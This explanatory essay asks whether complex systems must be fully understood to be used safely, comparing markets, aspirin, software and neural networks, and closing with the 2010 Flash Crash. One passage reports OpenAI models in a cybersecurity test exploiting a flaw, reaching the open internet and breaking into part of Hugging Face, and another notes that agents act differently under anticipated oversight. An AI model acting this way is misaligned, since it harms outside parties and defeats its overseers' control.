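# Do complex systems have to be fully understood to be used safely? Markets, industry, software and neural networks compared

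## What does it mean to understand a system, and to use it safely?

A complex system is one whose behaviour depends on so many interacting parts that understanding each part is not enough to predict what the whole will do. Stock exchanges, oil refineries and the software that runs an airline are examples, and no single person understands any of them completely. People still rely on them, mostly without trouble but occasionally with disastrous results.

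Neural networks, which today's chatbots run on, are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process has adjusted, not from rules that a person wrote. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even computer scientists struggle to say why such systems give a certain output for a given input. Some writers find this tolerable because society learned to use markets and factories that nobody fully understood, and they think it can use and govern neural networks in the same way. Others reply that the failures of neural networks are harder to predict, trace and repair, so experience with markets and factories does not apply to them. Much of this disagreement depends on the words "understand" and "safe", which each have more than one meaning.

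### Opaque to whom?

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity. He calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is "essentially" opaque to X when X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

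The definition names a person and a time, so calling something "opaque" is incomplete without saying to whom and when. A lift's brake is opaque to most people, but a mechanic can explain it. Other things are opaque to everyone for a time. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier gives the example of aspirin in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026). The drug went on sale in 1899, but a deeper scientific account of it came only in 1971. Some things may be opaque to anyone in principle. Humphreys puts most computer simulations in this group, because their calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce or follow them. The difference matters in practice because passengers can ask a mechanic about the brake, and research may one day explain a drug, but neither helps with a process that no human could ever know.

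Whether neural networks are opaque in principle is less clear than some of the literature suggests. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are. But one reason they give is that the underlying mathematics may not yet be known, which describes only present ignorance. Brunnermeier writes in his introduction of AI decision rules that people cannot interpret even in principle, but in his review of the computer science he claims only that current methods often fail. Humphreys himself concedes that a simulation would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found an exact solution to its equations, so what he calls "impossible" to know also depends on the methods available. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues similarly that new analytic techniques can reduce what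 is impossible to know about AI systems, though some systems may stay opaque even with the best techniques. The safest reading is that large neural networks are, in important respects, opaque to everyone at present, but that nobody has shown they must remain so.

Humphreys's definition also leaves unclear which elements of a process are relevant, as Beisbart (2021) shows with climate simulations in *Opacity thought through*. A scientist can know all the elements if each is the whole state of the model at a given date, because there are few of them. If each element is a single addition, there are far too many to check, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), argue that the relevant elements are the steps of a justification, and that a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey all of those steps. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity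 as the degree to which it is hard for humans to know and understand why the outcomes arise. He also rejects the reply that relevance depends on the investigator's interests, because that would make opacity arbitrary. Safety offers a less arbitrary standard, because the people responsible for a system have particular questions to answer about it.

### Knowing the mechanism and knowing the behaviour

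The mechanism of a system is the set of inner parts and steps that produce its behaviour. People can know a system's behaviour without knowing its mechanism, or the reverse. Doctors gave aspirin for seven decades based on clinical observation and statistics, and learning its mechanism did not change how they prescribed it. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Humphreys quotes, describes the reverse case. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it without bringing those concepts from elsewhere.

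However, knowing a system's behaviour well enough to act on it takes more than a run of correct predictions. A statistical relationship that holds under one economic policy can break when the policy changes, because people adjust to the new one. Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. A model may forecast next year well under current policy but wrongly predict the effects of a new policy.

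### Brunnermeier's definition

Brunnermeier has proposed a definition that takes account of this. He wrote it for the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, in a paper that is still a working draft. Someone understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if that person holds a representation of the world whose answer to the question would stay the same under any further correct detail about what lies beneath. The question has to fix three things: the quantity to find out, the interventions and changes of circumstance under which the answer must hold, and the tolerance within which two answers count as the same. A footnote puts the condition in symbols:

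‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε, for every correct refinement M′ of M and every i in 𝓘

For example, an engineer might want to know whether a lift can carry eight people. The car and passengers together weigh 1,400 kg, so she needs to know how much weight the rope can bear.

| Symbol | Meaning | The lift |
|---|---|---|
| M | the representation she holds | a rope of new, uniform steel |
| M′ | a correct and more detailed version of M | the same rope with its separate strands and its bending at the pulley |
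| i | one intervention or change | eight people step in at the top floor |
| 𝓘 | all the changes under which the answer must hold | any eight passengers, on any floor, this year |
| a(M, i) | the answer that follows from M under i | 6,000 kg |
| a(M′, i) | the answer that follows from M′ under i | 5,800 kg |
| ‖ ‖ | the size of the gap between the two answers | 200 kg |
| ε | the largest gap that makes no difference | 500 kg |

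The gap of 200 kg is within the tolerance. If the gap also stays within the tolerance for every other correct refinement, the engineer understands the lift for the purposes of this question, even though the uniform rope she assumes does not exist.

She now asks whether the lift will carry eight people after ten years in a damp shaft. The set 𝓘 now includes corrosion. Her model omits rust, so it still gives 6,000 kg, while a model that includes rust gives the true figure of 1,100 kg. The gap is 4,900 kg, and the true figure is less than the weight of the loaded car. She knows as much as before, but she does not understand the lift well enough to answer the new question.

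The owner can deal with this by paying for a study of corrosion, which improves M, or by replacing the rope every two years, which removes ten-year-old ropes from 𝓘. Replacement still requires knowing that two years of damp do little harm, but that is far easier to establish than a theory of corrosion.

The definition is harder to apply than the lift example makes it seem, for two reasons. First, as Brunnermeier says, a correct refinement can refute a claim to understand a system, but nothing can conclusively verify such a claim. The engineer cannot check every possible refinement, so she relies on long experience with steel ropes. Brunnermeier thinks that centuries of experience have likewise taught people how much detail is enough for questions about human behaviour, but that nobody has yet established this for AI agents. Second, someone has to decide what belongs in 𝓘, so the definition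 does not protect against changes that nobody thought to ask about. An owner who has never heard of rust, for example, will leave it out.

Brunnermeier allows for collective understanding, in which many people each understand a part and can rely on the others for the rest. He also uses the definition to describe asymmetric understanding, in which one party can anticipate the other, while the other systematically misreads the first.

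### When a simplification is true enough

The engineer's model of a uniform rope is false but still useful to her. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such devices felicitous falsehoods. Her standard example in *True Enough* (2017) is the ideal gas, a model that is not strictly true of any gas. It highlights important features of real gases and omits those that make no difference to the inquiry. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she further argues that a good model ought to omit such features, because too much information hides the patterns that understanding depends on. Weinberg's tape is a fair example of this.

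According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of *True Enough*, Elgin holds that how close to the truth is close enough depends on the purpose. For example, astronomers may treat planets as points when they calculate orbits. The reviewer adds that the role she leaves to truth is somewhat vague. For practical purposes, Brunnermeier's tolerance removes some of the vagueness by counting a simplification as true enough for a question if correcting it would change the answer by no more than ε. By that test, the uniform rope is true enough for the question about this year but not for the ten-year question.

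The two accounts differ on one point that matters for safety. Elgin counts skill in using information as part of understanding, whereas Brunnermeier makes understanding depend only on the representation and the question. An operator who has the right diagram but cannot work from it during an emergency would therefore understand the system on Brunnermeier's account but not on Elgin's. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) build on Elgin in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They want the people who decide whether to deploy an AI system to identify the simplifications in its safety case and defend each one as true enough for the decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

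### What counts as safe use

A system is used safely when the chance and size of harm stay within a limit that those responsible have accepted, so safe use can still involve some risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk in its entry *safety*. According to IEC's *tolerable risk* (2013), which risks are tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. According to a note in IEC's *safety* (2023), an entry on electrical energy storage, which risks are acceptable is to be decided case by case.

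Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. Some are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only once the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. British regulators have since extended it to other major industrial risks, but HSE explains that they don't apply precisely the same limits, because hazards differ between industries and people accept some more readily than others.

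Both the limit and the understanding that a use requires therefore depend on the stakes. One error in a thousand uses is a nuisance in a film recommender but intolerable in a lift brake. In Brunnermeier's terms, higher stakes usually call for a smaller ε and a larger 𝓘 that includes rare events. Barrett and colleagues describe the step from everyday reliability to that of aviation as a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

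An opaque system can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. Wood and Rebera imagine one that identifies threats for a security service and wrongly flags an unarmed man. If a guard looks at the video before anyone acts, the mistake does no further harm. If the same system is part of a weapon that chooses its own targets and fires on them, the mistake may kill the man. The guard understands the system no better than the weapon's operator does, but he has time to check whether it is right about this man.

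### How a neural network is trained

People design a neural network as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes on a transformed version of the sum. The weights usually start out random. In a typical case, the training program feeds in an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After very many repetitions the outputs become good, but nobody has written down the rule that the weights now embody.

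People are therefore familiar with the training procedure but not with the network it produces. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), drawing on Humphreys, states that people know the general forms a network can take but not much about how it builds its model, and it lists the details of the updating among the unknowns. That last claim needs qualifying, because programmers write the update rule and can read it. But they mostly cannot say why millions of updates produced these particular weights, or what a given group of weights contributes.

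Anyone who has all the weights can compute the network's output for any single input and record every number along the way. But as Brunnermeier observes, current methods often cannot turn such records into a faithful causal account of a complex decision. This limits what people can conclude about safety, because safety questions seldom concern a single input. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether a network will recommend a fatal dose to any patient, however a nurse words the request. Running the network answers this question only for the inputs tested. To answer it for the rest, people need what Brunnermeier calls compressed categories, which group situations together and keep only some of the distinctions between them. Interpretability research aims to supply these categories, which the weights do not come with, by explaining a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity.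 So far it has recovered some recognisable features from large models.

### The question in its exact form

If "full understanding" means a representation that no correct detail could overturn on any question, nobody fully understands a steel rope or a stock exchange, and a rule requiring such understanding would forbid lifts as well as neural networks. Critics of neural networks need a narrower claim, that safe use depends on certain questions which people can answer about the older systems but not about neural networks. Their opponents have to show either that people can answer those questions about neural networks too, or that some protection, like the guard at the video screen or the two-year rope, makes the answers unnecessary. The question is whether anyone needs full understanding for a given use and an accepted limit on harm and, if not, which questions someone must be able to answer,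 under which interventions and within what tolerance.

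## Do people already depend on systems that nobody understands?

Nobody understands every part of the world economy, and people still manage to buy bread. Some writers infer from facts of this kind that people do not have to understand neural networks either. Their reasoning, the argument from ordinary opacity, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People depend on many systems that nobody understands.
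2. They use many of these systems safely.
3. Neural networks resemble these systems in the respects that matter for safety.
4. Therefore, people can use neural networks safely without understanding them.

The writers who supply the material for this argument seldom set out all four lines, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

### The comparison with brains

At a summit in Geneva in May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, the head of *The Atlantic*, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company's failure to understand its models was a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but that people know Thompson can follow rules, and they can ask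 him why he thinks something. Altman added that the behaviour of OpenAI's models was "extremely well characterized".

He admitted that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, but thought that progress on it could help people verify safety claims. The same month, he told Harvard Magazine (2024) that people can understand these systems "in important ways", though perhaps not what every artificial neuron is doing.

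Altman is right that people can know how something behaves without knowing its mechanism. But people have long experience of how other humans act and can hold one another responsible, and they have neither advantage with neural networks. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2023) observes in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that nobody can prove a human leader will never do anything "crazy", but people take some comfort from knowing that the leader will also suffer if things go wrong. Later in the Geneva interview, Altman called it a mistake to assume that AI systems think like humans, and said that he tries to regard them as an alien intelligence. If he is right, experience with human brains is a poor guide to AI systems.

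Asking a model to explain itself also reveals less than Altman's comparison implies. Brunnermeier points out that the explanation is another output of the model and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. People misreport their own reasons too, but others can compare what they say with a lifetime's knowledge of human motives.

Brunnermeier recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw, reached the open internet and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These were newer models running with fewer safeguards, so the incident does not refute Altman's claim that the behaviour of the 2024 models was well characterised. But it suggests that knowing how one generation of models behaves may not help people much to predict how the next will behave.

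### Emergent orders and irreducible computations

Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, calls neural networks "emergent orders" in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He means organised systems that develop without a central organiser, and his other examples include markets, crystals, brains and biological evolution. Such systems search a vast range of possibilities and keep what works, so there may be no simple reason why they turn out as they do. Ball therefore thinks that people may never explain neural networks perfectly, and that regulations which depend on perfect explanations will age badly. But he expects engineers to make the networks fairly predictable, and maybe very predictable.

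Ball was responding to a US Senate roadmap on AI policy. In the passage he quotes, the Senate asks for transparency, explainability and testing in high-risk uses. This is much less than perfect explanation, so his argument doesn't refute most of the request. He also quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who suspects that most features in a neural network may be too rare for researchers to detect. Olah considers these features less important because they are uncommon, but this is doubtful for safety, since many of the worst accidents happen in uncommon circumstances.

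Ball argues that the limits to explanation are deep, relying on Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. Some calculations have shortcuts. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, which is 500,500, without the need for 999 additions. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. Even someone who knows all its rules can find out what it will do only by running it or doing as much work.

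In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram looked for such processes in models so much simpler than ordinary neural networks that he could draw everything that happened inside them. He changed their parts at random and kept every change that did not make their errors worse. The models learned their tasks, but the drawings showed very complicated activity with no simple scheme behind it. Wolfram concludes that training picks up whatever processes happen to work, much as a builder might make a wall from stones lying around. He thinks engineers who insisted on systems they could understand would have to give up the most powerful kinds of computation.

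This is suggestive, but Wolfram's evidence comes from small models, and he expects but has not proved that the processes in them are irreducible. He also holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, regularities that make some of its behaviour easy to predict. A gas as a whole, for example, obeys simple laws. Safety requires only a pocket that covers the question someone needs to answer, such as whether a network will ever recommend a fatal dose. Wolfram does not know whether neural networks have pockets that cover the things people care about.

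Wolfram is most reassuring in his earlier essay, where he says that if AI systems come to run much of the world, things will often happen for reasons people do not quite know, as already happens with the weather. People will have to arrange their civilisation, he writes, so that the surprises do not matter very much. He weakens the comparison by adding that living things have had billions of years to evolve ways of coping with nature, whereas people are starting from scratch with AI. He does not mention that people never chose to have weather, whereas a hospital can choose whether to use a neural network. The fact that people survive unpredictable storms is therefore a weak reason to install an unpredictable system.

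### Markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the idea that large AI models are intelligent agents in the making and instead compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. (Danzig also groups these systems together in *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*.) All of these systems reduce a mass of human information to a simplified form that people can use. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices do this for the economy, so buyers need not know how anyone produced the goods. Large models do it for text, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier job applicants.

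Farrell and colleagues do not take the likeness between large models and markets as reassurance, even though people live well enough with markets. Every simplification leaves something out, and trouble can build up there unnoticed. They say that before 2008 central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the crisis then began. They also point out that the institutions that made older technologies tolerable, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking, "did not emerge on their own" but took long efforts by people inside and outside those industries.

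Two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, give harsher examples in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers could purchase it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat for the whole lot to earn a better grade. Farmers felt the owners were robbing them but found it hard to explain how. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death.

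These cases count against the second premise, that people use such systems safely. Some markets and bureaucracies have become fairly safe, but often only after they did serious damage and people then added protections. The familiar examples are also a biased sample. People tend to abandon or restrict the systems that hurt them, so a list of opaque things in use today will leave out most of the harmful ones. In the late 1950s, for example, many pregnant women took the sedative thalidomide, whose mechanism nobody knew, and it caused severe deformities in thousands of children before its makers withdrew it.

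Farrell and his co-authors also limit their comparison to models that produce content such as text and images. They accept that future systems may be more like agents and leave open how people should deal with those.

### How much individuals understand

Some psychology research supports the first premise, that people depend on systems nobody understands. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on how well people think they understand everyday things. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote out step by step how each part's action causes the next. They then tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism,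 read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Later studies also found it in experts and children. One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves.

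The experiments show that individuals understand the things they rely on less well than they think, but not that society fails to understand those things. The participants could read an expert's explanation of each mechanism, including the zip, which suggests that somebody did understand how it worked.

In another experiment, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb gave people news briefs about invented discoveries, such as glowing rocks. According to *You Understand, So I Understand*, people who learn that someone else understands a thing tend to feel that they understand it too, even though nobody has explained it to them. This is harmless if the experts exist. But people who wrongly believed that experts understood neural networks would presumably feel the same confidence, so public confidence is not evidence that anyone understands them.

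### What people understand together

Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958) is the best-known illustration of knowledge that no individual has. Read, an American campaigner for free markets, has a pencil describe its own manufacture and claim that no single person knows how to make it. Loggers fell the cedar, miners dig the graphite, and other people make the lacquer, the metal band and the eraser. Most of them never meet. Read wanted to show that an economy can coordinate this work without anyone in charge. His example also shows that there are people who know how to do each step.

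The philosopher John Hardwig found the same pattern in science. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he discusses a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it alone. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something when only other people have the evidence for it, or the group is what knows it. In both cases, knowledge depends on reasonable trust in others.

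Brunnermeier states that trust in a group's understanding is justified if each part of the system is understood by at least one member, and if institutions allow people to evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. For example, if a supplier sends a pencil factory gritty graphite, someone at the factory will notice and buy from another supplier. Professional credentials, peer review, regulators and courts provide similar checks on doctors and engineers.

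A group can have a specialist for every part of a complex system and still not understand the whole, because the parts can interact in ways that none of the specialists expects. Brunnermeier's definition allows for this by requiring the members' partial knowledge to answer the question once someone has put it together.

The main objection to the argument from ordinary opacity is that a group may understand something that most people don't. No single person knows how to make a pencil, but a group of people does. Large neural networks are still opaque, in important respects, even to the groups that build them, so the safe use of pencils is little evidence that neural networks can be used safely.

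| System | Who can explain the mechanism? | What do users rely on? |
|---|---|---|
| A zip | many engineers | a known design, and faults that anyone can see |
| A pencil | no single person, but specialists for every step | firms that check one another's goods |
| Aspirin, 1899 to 1971 | nobody | clinical observation and statistics |
| A human brain | nobody in full at present | long experience of people, and ways to hold them responsible |
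| A large neural network in 2026 | nobody in full at present | tests of its behaviour, partial interpretability and the developer's controls |

Defenders of the argument can drop the pencil and still cite the brain, which nobody understands, and aspirin, which people used before anyone understood how it worked. The objection doesn't refute their argument, but it leaves them with far fewer examples.

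### Seventy years of aspirin

Aspirin is probably the best remaining example of people depending on something that nobody understood. It went on sale in 1899, but it was 1971 before the pharmacologist John Vane published an account of how it works. He found that the drug stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that play a part in pain, fever and inflammation.

Brunnermeier holds that society already understood aspirin well enough before then for the questions doctors were asking. Doctors knew what dose would relieve a headache, and further chemistry was not going to overturn that. Brunnermeier gives two conditions that made this possible. First, the drug's effects were stable, and it did not "adapt, strategize, or fabricate evidence about itself". Second, people had good reason to trust the scientific institutions that studied it.

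Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, but doctors could learn about such effects by observing patients and then decide which risks to accept. Those observations stayed useful because a tablet from 1950 had the same effects as one from 1900. Evidence about AI agents, which act with delegated authority, goes out of date much faster. Brunnermeier notes that the agents' behaviour changes with the wording of instructions, retraining, the setting in which people use them, and the oversight they anticipate.

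Some neural networks are more like aspirin than others. If a hospital uses a network with fixed weights to look for fractures in X-rays, it can compare the results with what doctors later find and build up a record like a drug's. That record will hold as long as the patients and scanners stay roughly the same. An agent that makes plans and responds to what people do is much less like aspirin. The aspirin case therefore supports using some neural networks without knowing their mechanism, in stable tasks where people can observe the outcomes, but it does not support the argument's general conclusion.

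The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain draws a more worrying lesson from medicine. In 2019 he introduced the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer that works before they can explain why it works. The explanation sometimes comes later, as Vane's did for aspirin. Zittrain worries that machine learning creates these debts much faster than people can find the explanations, and that the debts interact. If nobody knows how two drugs work, the only way to find out whether the combination is dangerous is to test it. Ten such drugs make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The same problem arises when neural networks use one another's outputs as inputs, so an owner who has tested each network separately may still not know what they will do together.

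### A unique flaw or bad engineering?

The researcher Emma Engström goes further than Zittrain and claims that incomprehensibility is a flaw unique to AI. Taken literally, this is too strong, because nobody understood how aspirin worked for seventy years, and the brain is still largely not understood. But people didn't design the brain, and it is easier to defend the weaker claim that people rarely build a machine, inspect every number inside it and still can't say how it reaches its decisions.

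The computer scientist Joshua Kroll takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that no software is wholly inscrutable. He says people can always study what its designers wanted it to do, how they built it, its inputs and outputs, and the results of using it. He calls it malpractice for a company to train a system on whatever data it has, without asking what the system should capture, and then say that nobody can understand the result. He notes that aircraft are complex too, but their makers still give strong guarantees of safety.

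One of his examples is a model used to decide who gets a loan. It might learn that well-dressed applicants tend to repay, because they tend to have higher incomes. But nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily borrow a suit. A lender who validates the model properly should discover this and reject the model, without having to trace every calculation inside it.

Kroll agrees with Altman that it may often be unnecessary to know the exact mechanism of a system, "just as we do not understand how humans make decisions". But the law punishes doctors who fall below the standard of their profession, even though they cannot foresee every outcome, and Kroll wants a similar standard for people who deploy software. They would have to disclose their assumptions and their reasons for thinking the system adequate to its purpose.

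He writes in his summary that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, but later admits that learning technologies are generally hard to understand at that level. Calling this malpractice assigns blame but does not explain the mechanisms. His standard also works best for systems with a definite purpose. A lender can say what a credit model is for and test whether it does that. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot predict everything users will ask of it, so it can show that the chatbot is adequate for the uses it has tested, but has much less evidence about the rest.

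## How are financial markets kept working when nobody can predict them?

A stock market has no designer who could disclose the assumptions behind it, as Kroll asks people who deploy software to do, and nobody can reliably predict its prices a week ahead. Millions of people still keep their pensions in it. They can do this partly because people can use prices without understanding much of what determines them, and partly because regulators and exchanges limit the damage from wrong prices.

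### What prices save people from knowing

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. A central planner can't collect such facts as statistics, because statistics lump things together despite differences in location and quality that may matter for a decision.

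Hayek's best-known example is tin. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes more expensive and people use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer, so the users of those cut back too. Very few of these people know what started it, and Hayek finds it very significant that the original cause makes no difference to what they should do. He compares them to an engineer who watches a few dials.

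This argument is about how resources reach the people who need them most. It does not show that prices are stable, and Hayek admits that the adjustments are probably never perfect. The cause of a price change also matters in some cases. Someone thinking of buying a share that has just lost a third of its value needs to know whether the company is in trouble or a large investor is merely selling in a hurry.

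In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), Hayek distinguished between predicting events and predicting patterns. Biologists can't use the theory of evolution to predict which species will appear next, but they can use it to rule out horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings. Likewise, an economist can't forecast the price of tin on a given day, but can say that a shortage will raise it. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek attributed these limits to missing data, because people can measure only some of the facts that matter in complex fields. Scheall argues in *Lesser degrees of explanation* that Hayek's view also implies a problem with the theories themselves.

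Knowing a pattern can be enough for safety. For example, prices fall very fast when a large seller meets few buyers. A regulator who knows this can prepare for such a fall without knowing when it will come.

### Limits that need no forecast

Several of these preparations are financial cushions. Capital requirements make banks and brokers fund part of their assets with shareholders' money. A bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital can lose $8 before its lenders lose anything.

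Margin does a similar job for a single trade. Someone who buys a futures contract, which gains or loses value with the price of something else, pays a deposit called initial margin and has to pay more if the price falls. On a $1.8 billion trade in share-index futures, the deposit was about $83 million, according to a press article that Morse reposted on a traders' forum. The further payments have to come quickly because the deposit is 4.6% of the trade, so a 5% fall in price would cost the buyer more than the whole deposit.

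Traders' margin payments go to a clearing house, a company that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If one trader can't pay, the clearing house uses that trader's margin and then, if necessary, a fund that all its members pay into, so neither side has to investigate the other's finances. Position limits cap the number of contracts one trader may hold, which makes it less likely that one trader's failure will exhaust the fund.

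None of these rules depends on a forecast of tomorrow's prices. But someone has to judge how bad a day could get, which means estimating the range of changes that Brunnermeier calls 𝓘. If the true range is wider than the estimate, the cushions are too thin, as many banks found in 2008 with securities made from mortgages.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had been weak all day on 6 May 2010 because of bad economic news from Europe. In the afternoon they collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The standard account is a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash*.

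At 2:32 p.m. Eastern Time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The report did not name the seller, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

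This rule created a feedback loop. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, and they soon began to trade the contracts among themselves. Each resale counted as volume, so the program sold faster even though few lasting buyers had appeared. According to the joint report, these firms traded about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The program responded to volume and ignored the price, the dial in Hayek's comparison, which would have shown that buyers were running out.

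By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what they had been that morning. At that moment, computers at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

The exchange had installed this safeguard to deal with stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. In a thin market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The exchange's software checks whether a chain of stop orders would move the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. If so, it blocks all trades for a few seconds, though people can still add, change or withdraw orders. An auction then sets a new price. According to testimony by CME Group, the E-mini reopened at around 1,056.50 and reached 1,097 within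 three minutes, a gain of almost 4%.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Some traders had been buying cheap futures and selling shares at the same time, which had already spread the fall to the stock market, where there were now hardly any buyers for many sell orders. Procter & Gamble lost about 37%, as the chair of the SEC told Congress the following week, and one share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny. At the other extreme, someone paid $100,000 for a share in the auction house Sotheby's, the finance professor James Angel told the Senate Homeland Security Committee. The Dow Jones index fell by as much as 1,010 points, or about 9%, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). The E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08 p.m., and the Dow finished the day down 347 points.

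### Five months to reconstruct half an hour

Five days after the crash of 6 May 2010, the regulators still couldn't say what had happened. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*, Chilton (2010), himself a CFTC commissioner, called it unacceptable for them to answer "We don't know". CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full report to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The CME alone had more than 3 million system messages to review for a single hour of its trading, and the stock exchanges each had separate records.

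The full report did not settle what caused the crash. It puts most weight on the large sale in an already nervous market, but Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, read it as showing "no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues, whose early results the report had drawn on, later published a closer study of the high-frequency traders. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. They compared the crash with the three days before it and found that the way these firms' holdings moved with prices did not change when the market fell. At least for the E-mini, this contradicts the popular story, which the Los Angeles Times also told, that computerised traders panicked and stopped trading.

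These firms did not necessarily make the market safer. All the short-term intermediaries, including slower ones, never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, whereas the fund wanted to sell 75,000. They had no obligation to buy, and they could not have absorbed a sale of that size without a large fall in price.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the large seller's own orders. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise them as arguing that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Normally, when one becomes cheaper than the other, traders buy it and sell the other until the gap closes. If traders stopped doing this, sellers in the E-mini lost access to buyers elsewhere. On this account, the same sale might have done much less harm if the markets had stayed connected. The data company Nanex claimed that the seller never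 placed orders designed to trade at once, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were of that kind.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large sell orders in the E-mini that he intended to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think that more people want to sell than really do. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, though his conviction did not establish that he caused the crash. The CFTC claimed that his orders had contributed to the imbalance behind it, but he had switched his program off a few minutes before the steepest fall, and many economists doubt that they had much effect.

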